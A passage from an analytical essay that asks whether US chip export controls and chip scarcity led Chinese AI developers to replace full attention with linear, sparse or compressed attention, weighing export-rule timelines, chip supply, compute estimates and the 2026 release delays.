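Outsiders may also prefer a simple story. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* presents the export controls as a catalyst for Chinese innovation, and the company's business depends on open models. Huxiu's introduction says that Azhar and Petrovic want to show that the controls don't work, and compares their view to that of Nvidia's chief executive, who would like to sell more chips to China. Kyle Chan's written testimony to a US House committee is more cautious, attributing Chinese companies' limited computing power to both export controls and a lack of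 capital. So even if a company adopted a design because it had too few chips, a lack of money might be part of the reason.

Technical reports have a different weakness. Researchers write them for engineers and users, usually after the design has succeeded. An introduction about agents suits those readers, whatever first prompted the work. Companies also have legal and political reasons to say little about their chips. Moonshot says in its K3 post that it tested the model's programming on Nvidia chips and on chips from an unnamed "alternative vendor".

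Developers' silence about shortages is therefore weak evidence that shortages didn't matter. Still, some developers do discuss hardware. DeepSeek was open about fitting V3 to the H800. In its model card for the Qwen4 preview, Alibaba cites accelerators with little memory as a reason for adding a large lookup table of short word sequences, but its stated reason for using sparse attention is speed on long texts.

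Details that companies had no need to emphasise may be more reliable than their stated motives. According to a footnote to the K3 post, Moonshot ran one evaluation on H20s instead of the H100s used in the official version, and adapted the speed requirements of another to the H20. Ant measured training speed on H800s and inference speed on a single H20. These details show that both companies worked with restricted chips, but not whether either would have kept full attention if it could have bought better ones.

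## Chip supply, export controls and the timing of adoption

Nvidia designed the H800 and the H20 to comply with the US export rules then in force, so the chips named in Chinese technical reports changed as the rules did. The rules limited different aspects of chip performance in different years, and until 2025 Chinese companies could buy chips with as much memory bandwidth as an H100.

### From the H100 to the H20

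*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. The score was the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Exporters needed a licence to sell such a chip to China, and the bureau would normally refuse one.

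The H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16) and has links of 900 gigabytes per second, so the rule covered it. The H800 seems to have the same score but links of only 400 gigabytes per second, which kept it outside the rule. The rule did not count traffic between a chip and its memory when measuring link speed. From October 2022, the rule therefore slowed communication in large training clusters, but Chinese companies could still buy chips that ran attention as fast as an H100.

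A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced this test with simpler thresholds, which took effect on November 17, 2023. Slow links no longer exempted a fast chip, so the H800 fell under the controls. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scores about 2,400. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) gives it a sixth of the computing power of the H200, a later version of the H100, and calls it the strongest chip Chinese firms could legally get at the time. The new rule thus removed most of the computing power per chip without reducing memory bandwidth.

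The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) then restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because advanced AI models need its capacity and speed. Exporters had to comply by December 31, 2024. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), an exception covers some memory with less than 3.3 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre. The restriction mainly affected Chinese chip makers such as Huawei, which need separate memory for their own processors. Companies that bought H20s still got 96 GB of memory with each one.

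That changed on April 9, 2025, when the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two (Nvidia, 2025). Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, report that it applied to AMD's MI308 as well. For the first time, a chip's memory bandwidth alone could keep it out of China. Chinese companies already had many H20s, though. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended on April 27.

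Three months into the ban, the government said it would approve licences for the H20 and the MI308, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*.

### The H200

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% payment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the chips travel from Taiwan to the United States for testing, where the government collects the payment as an import tariff, and then go on to China.

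In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of license applications to export chips to China if the chips score below 21,000 in total processing performance and have less than 6.5 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The number shipped to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports from a congressional hearing that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by February 24.

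### Computing power rented abroad

Chinese companies could also use chips they weren't allowed to import by renting them in other countries. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists third-party computing among the parts of the supply chain that remained open to them. The US government moved to close this route in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

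According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters have needed a licence since November 19 to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides Chinese-owned companies with computing power above a combined score of 12 million. Linked data centres count as one. Operators that already provided more than this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for American-owned customers.

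A score of 12 million corresponds to about 760 H100s, little more than a third of the number of H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its training required about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A data centre at the limit, running at 40% of its theoretical speed, would need about a year to do this with 16-bit numbers, or six months with 8-bit ones. Chinese companies can still rent smaller amounts of computing power at separate sites, but that suits serving customers better than training a large model.

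### How much computing power China has

Published estimates of the gap in AI computing power between the United States and China agree fairly well on the present but differ widely on the future. Azhar and Petrovic, whose account of their visits to Chinese laboratories Huxiu republished in Chinese, estimate that the United States had three times as much deployable AI computing power as China in 2023 and nearly eight times as much by early 2026. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) cites a researcher who says the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China has 10%. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms under looser and stricter export controls.

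| Estimate | Year | US computing power as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|---|
| Azhar and Petrovic | 2023 | 3 |
| Azhar and Petrovic | early 2026 | nearly 8 |
| Researcher cited by EconoTimes | 2026 | about 7 |
| Rhodium Group, looser controls | 2027 | 7 |
| Rhodium Group, looser controls | 2030 | 3 to 5 |
| Rhodium Group, stricter controls | 2027 | 12 |
| Rhodium Group, stricter controls | 2030 | 5 to 17 |

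The ranges for 2030 depend on how many chips China can make itself. Huawei plans to ship 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, according to Huxiu. By the specifications used earlier, each chip has 40% to 50% of an H100's computing power and bandwidth but 40% to 60% more memory, although Huxiu calls the two roughly equal. The planned shipments would add the equivalent of 300,000 to 380,000 H100s in computing power, about 310,000 to 360,000 in bandwidth, and 1.05 to 1.2 million in memory.

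Those chips would need 84 to 96 million gigabytes of memory. Huawei has to get it from Chinese factories, from stocks imported before the HBM rule, or through exceptions and smuggling. The memory can be slower than Nvidia's, which makes it easier to produce, but a plan for chips doesn't show how much memory China can make.

Buyers outside China had supply problems too. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers. The bureau would have had little reason to require this if chips had been plentiful. Even a server with Nvidia's B300 chips ran short of cache space in SemiAnalysis' test. Pressure on memory is therefore not specific to China, although export controls made it worse there.

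### Which chips the developers used

A researcher cited by EconoTimes estimates that roughly a third of the AI chips in China were made there, a third were imported legally, and a third were brought in by getting around export controls. These shares are uncertain, especially for smuggling, but they suggest that most of the chips are foreign. Companies also disclose only partial information about the chips they use.

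| Developer | Chips on record |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | H800s for training V3; Huawei chips for some training and inference |
| Ant | H800s for training Ring-linear; an H20 for its inference tests |
| MiniMax | H800s for measuring the speed of its sparse attention |
| Moonshot | H20s for evaluations and speed tests; rented chips abroad |
| Alibaba | Nvidia chips in Malaysia; Chinese chips planned for training its next model |

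The entry on DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips comes from Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research quoted by EconoTimes. The article doesn't say which models were involved. It also reports Alibaba's plan. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions Moonshot's overseas computing power and a New York Times report that another company ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, Malaysia.

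Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, cites a report by the broker Donghai Securities that Chinese developers are moving to trillion-parameter models that handle million-token contexts and are fully adapted to Chinese chips. This description fits DeepSeek better than Moonshot, whose published KDA software still needs an Nvidia GPU.

### Adoption did not follow the rules closely

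If tighter rules caused developers to change their attention designs, the changes should follow the rules after a fairly consistent delay.

| Period | Strongest Nvidia chip for China | Full attention | Linear, sparse or compressed attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | DeepSeek-V2, V3 | MiniMax-01 |
| April to July 2025 | weaker than the H20 | Qwen3 235B, Kimi K2 | MiniMax-M1 |
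| July 2025 to January 2026 | H20, with a licence | MiniMax M2, GLM-4.7 | DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear |
| January to August 2026 | H200, with a licence | MiniMax M2.5, M2.7, Kimi K2.5 to K2.7, Hy3-preview | Qwen3.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, MiniMax M3, Kimi K3, Hy4-preview |

The release dates only partly fit the idea that export controls prompted the new designs. A cluster of them appeared in September and October 2025, about half a year after the H20 ban, but DeepSeek had published Native Sparse Attention in February, before the ban. MiniMax-01 came out only weeks after the HBM rule, too soon for that rule to have shaped it. Most of the large developers changed their main models in 2026, after the government had eased its policy, at least on paper.

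Developers choose a design long before they release a model, so the models of early 2026 could still be responses to the H20 ban. But allowing for such delays makes the claim hard to refute. Only about six weeks between October 2022 and April 2026 were more than a year after the most recent tightening of export controls, so a release at almost any time in that period would seem to follow a new restriction.

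The timing of adoption fits changes in chip supply better than changes in export rules. According to EconoTimes, smuggling seems to have peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025 and then declined, while prices for restricted chips in China rose. Apart from MiniMax, the main Chinese developers began to move away from full attention in September 2025. This timing is consistent with a shortage, although the apparent decline in smuggling might only mean that smugglers became harder to detect.

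Demand was growing at the same time. Azhar and Petrovic estimate that Chinese services processed about 9,000 trillion tokens a month by February 2026, more than twice as many as the main Western providers. According to an editor's note in Huxiu, the official figure was about 140 trillion a day in March, or about half the estimate on a monthly basis. China's computing power had also grown since 2023, so developers were short of chips partly because so many people were using their models. This makes it hard to treat scarcity and demand as rival explanations.

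### Developers with enough chips changed too

Google, Meta and OpenAI replaced full attention in many layers of their models before most Chinese developers did, and Nvidia, which makes AI chips itself, has built hybrid models with Mamba-2 layers. Export controls on China can't have forced any of these companies to make the change, so developers can move away from full attention without being short of chips.

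The evidence is weaker for the particular designs that spread in China. No American open-weight model in Raschka's gallery has learned sparse selection or linear attention with the delta rule. The best counterexample is Upstage's Solar Open 2, which uses Moonshot's KDA even though export controls don't bar South Korean companies from Nvidia's best chips. But Upstage adopted a finished design, so its choice shows only that KDA appeals to companies outside China once somebody else has done the research, not whether a company with plenty of chips would have developed KDA or DeepSeek's indexer.

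American developers can also run short of chips, so the comparison rules out export controls as a necessary cause more firmly than it rules out chip scarcity in general.

### Chinese developers kept full attention for years

Chip scarcity was evidently not enough to make Chinese companies adopt linear or sparse attention. By August 2025 they had been under export controls for nearly three years, yet the gallery's 11 Chinese models released so far that year all used full attention in every layer. The clearest case is MiniMax, which had a working hybrid in January 2025 but went back to full attention in October, even though the US government had banned the H20 in April. Moonshot kept full attention in Kimi K2's successors, and Tencent released a full-attention model in April 2026.

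These companies faced the same rules, but the shortage was worse for some than for others. Huxiu describes ByteDance as far ahead of the other Chinese developers in money and computing power, and as the main exception to their openness. Comparing ByteDance's main models with those of smaller companies would be a better test than comparing countries, because the rules, language and market are the same. But ByteDance keeps those models closed, and Ouro-Thinking, its only model in the count of full-attention releases, is a poor guide to them.

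The long delay between the 2022 export controls and adoption also fits the view that developers were waiting for better methods. They adopted the delta rule and trainable sparse selection soon after these became practical in 2024 and early 2025.

### Did the designs save what was scarce?

On an H20, computing power is the scarcest resource, so a developer who depends on H20s has reason to prefer linear attention or selection. Moonshot's KDA suits the H20 well, and the company tested its software on that chip. The MLA layers used alongside KDA suit the chip badly, though K3.1 Pro reduced this problem by making them sparse. Moonshot also rents chips abroad, which may be much newer, so MLA's poor fit could mean that H20s were not its main chips.

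DeepSeek's MLA suited its H800s, and its later designs saved different resources. Nine months after the HBM rule, V3.2 added an indexer that made the cache larger, which would be an odd choice if memory were DeepSeek's main concern. DeepSeek-V4 made the cache much smaller and stores the parameters of its mixture-of-experts blocks as 4-bit numbers. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that existing chips perform this arithmetic no faster than with 8-bit parameters, so for now the 4-bit format saves memory and bandwidth. These changes look more like a response to scarce memory, but they came more than a year after the rule.

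The savings are useful on any chip, so operators have good reason to prefer V4 whether they use an H100 or a 950PR. At a million tokens, V3.2's 16-bit cache for one user takes 90 GB, more than an H100 holds, while V4-Pro's takes about 10 GB. Ignoring the space needed for parameters, one H100 could hold seven V4-Pro caches and one 950PR could hold ten.

Chinese developers may be limited by memory bandwidth as well as capacity. Huawei's 950PR has more memory than an H100 but less than half the bandwidth, so reading less of the cache matters more on that chip than storing less of it. Sparse selection would therefore suit it better than compression alone. DeepSeek's V4 uses both, and the company has reportedly used Huawei chips for some of its work. But without knowing which chips serve V4, outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek chose this design to suit Huawei's chips.

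This comparison is the best evidence for the scarcity explanation, because several Chinese designs suit the chips their developers are known to have used. The evidence is still modest, since a design that saves computation, bandwidth and memory at once will suit almost any shortage.

### Earlier and further, or slower and more cautious?

Scarcity may have led Chinese developers to use these designs in more layers than they otherwise would have. There is less evidence that it made them adopt the designs sooner. Only Chinese models in the gallery have sparse or compressed attention in nearly all layers, but Chinese developers didn't start earlier than American developers of open-weight models.

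A chip shortage also leaves less computing power for experiments. According to the summary at the top of the Huxiu article, several Chinese organisations accept only changes that improve efficiency by more than 20%. Such a threshold favours sparse attention for million-token agent tasks, where the savings are many times larger, but counts against it for models trained and used mainly on short texts. It could also exclude small improvements that a company with more chips would test and combine.

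The computing power needed to test an attention design depends greatly on the size of the experiment. Each of MiniMax's test models used 6 billion parameters per token and trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which took about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, excluding attention. That is about 1% of the operations used to pre-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even a data centre at the November 2026 limit could finish such a run in about four days at the same 40% efficiency. A company short of chips can therefore still run a matched trial at this scale, but it can't easily spare the chip time to train a full-size model on an unproven design and then discard it.

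Chinese developers partly solved this problem by sharing results. Huxiu notes that their computing power is split among many companies with their own models, but that most of these companies publish papers and parameters and that researchers move between them. Xiaomi, for example, adopted two efficiency methods that DeepSeek had published, and Z.ai could use DeepSeek's indexer in GLM-5 without repeating the failed attempts behind it. This sharing probably sped up adoption more than scarcity slowed it. Competition and openness might have had the same effect without export controls, so the fast spread is weak evidence that the controls caused it.

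### The delays of late 2026

By November 2026, the large Chinese developers had replaced much of the full attention in their models, yet several were falling behind on releases. The Business Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but didn't. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, and the new rule on overseas data centres could delay its release into 2027. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all its overseas computing power.

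Tencent announced in November that its next model would be late, according to EconoTimes. Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly for a year before returning to its earlier pace in 2028.

Chips are not the only cause. One of the people who spoke to The Business Times blamed part of Z.ai's delay on American companies' safeguards against distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one). The rule had been in force for only a week when the article appeared, so it can't explain why GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule. Moonshot's longer interval is a worst-case forecast. The companies may also want to emphasise the damage while the bureau is still accepting comments on the rule.

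On November 23, Z.ai released a partial substitute, GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says that a new design makes GLM-5.4 as good as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. But Z.ai still wants to train the larger model, which suggests that it sees GLM-5.4 as a stopgap.

Linear and sparse attention give only small speedups at the text lengths used in most pre-training, which is consistent with the delays. They can let a limited supply of chips serve more customers and run more reinforcement learning, but pre-training a 3-trillion-parameter model still requires processing trillions of tokens in its feed-forward layers. Similarly, Sun says in EconoTimes that Chinese chips can handle some inference but that frontier training needs the most advanced processors.

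Sun also thinks that DeepSeek may be better placed than Z.ai or Moonshot, because it designed its software and hardware use for efficiency and has experience with Huawei chips. The next models should show more directly how much the loss of overseas computing power matters. If Alibaba trains a competitive model on Chinese chips, the loss will matter less than the current delays suggest.

Data-centre operators in Asia have already begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting a B300 fell 7% in November to $7.19 an hour, according to figures in The Business Times. Part of the fall may have other causes, but if Chinese developers lose access to these chips, companies elsewhere will find them slightly easier to get.
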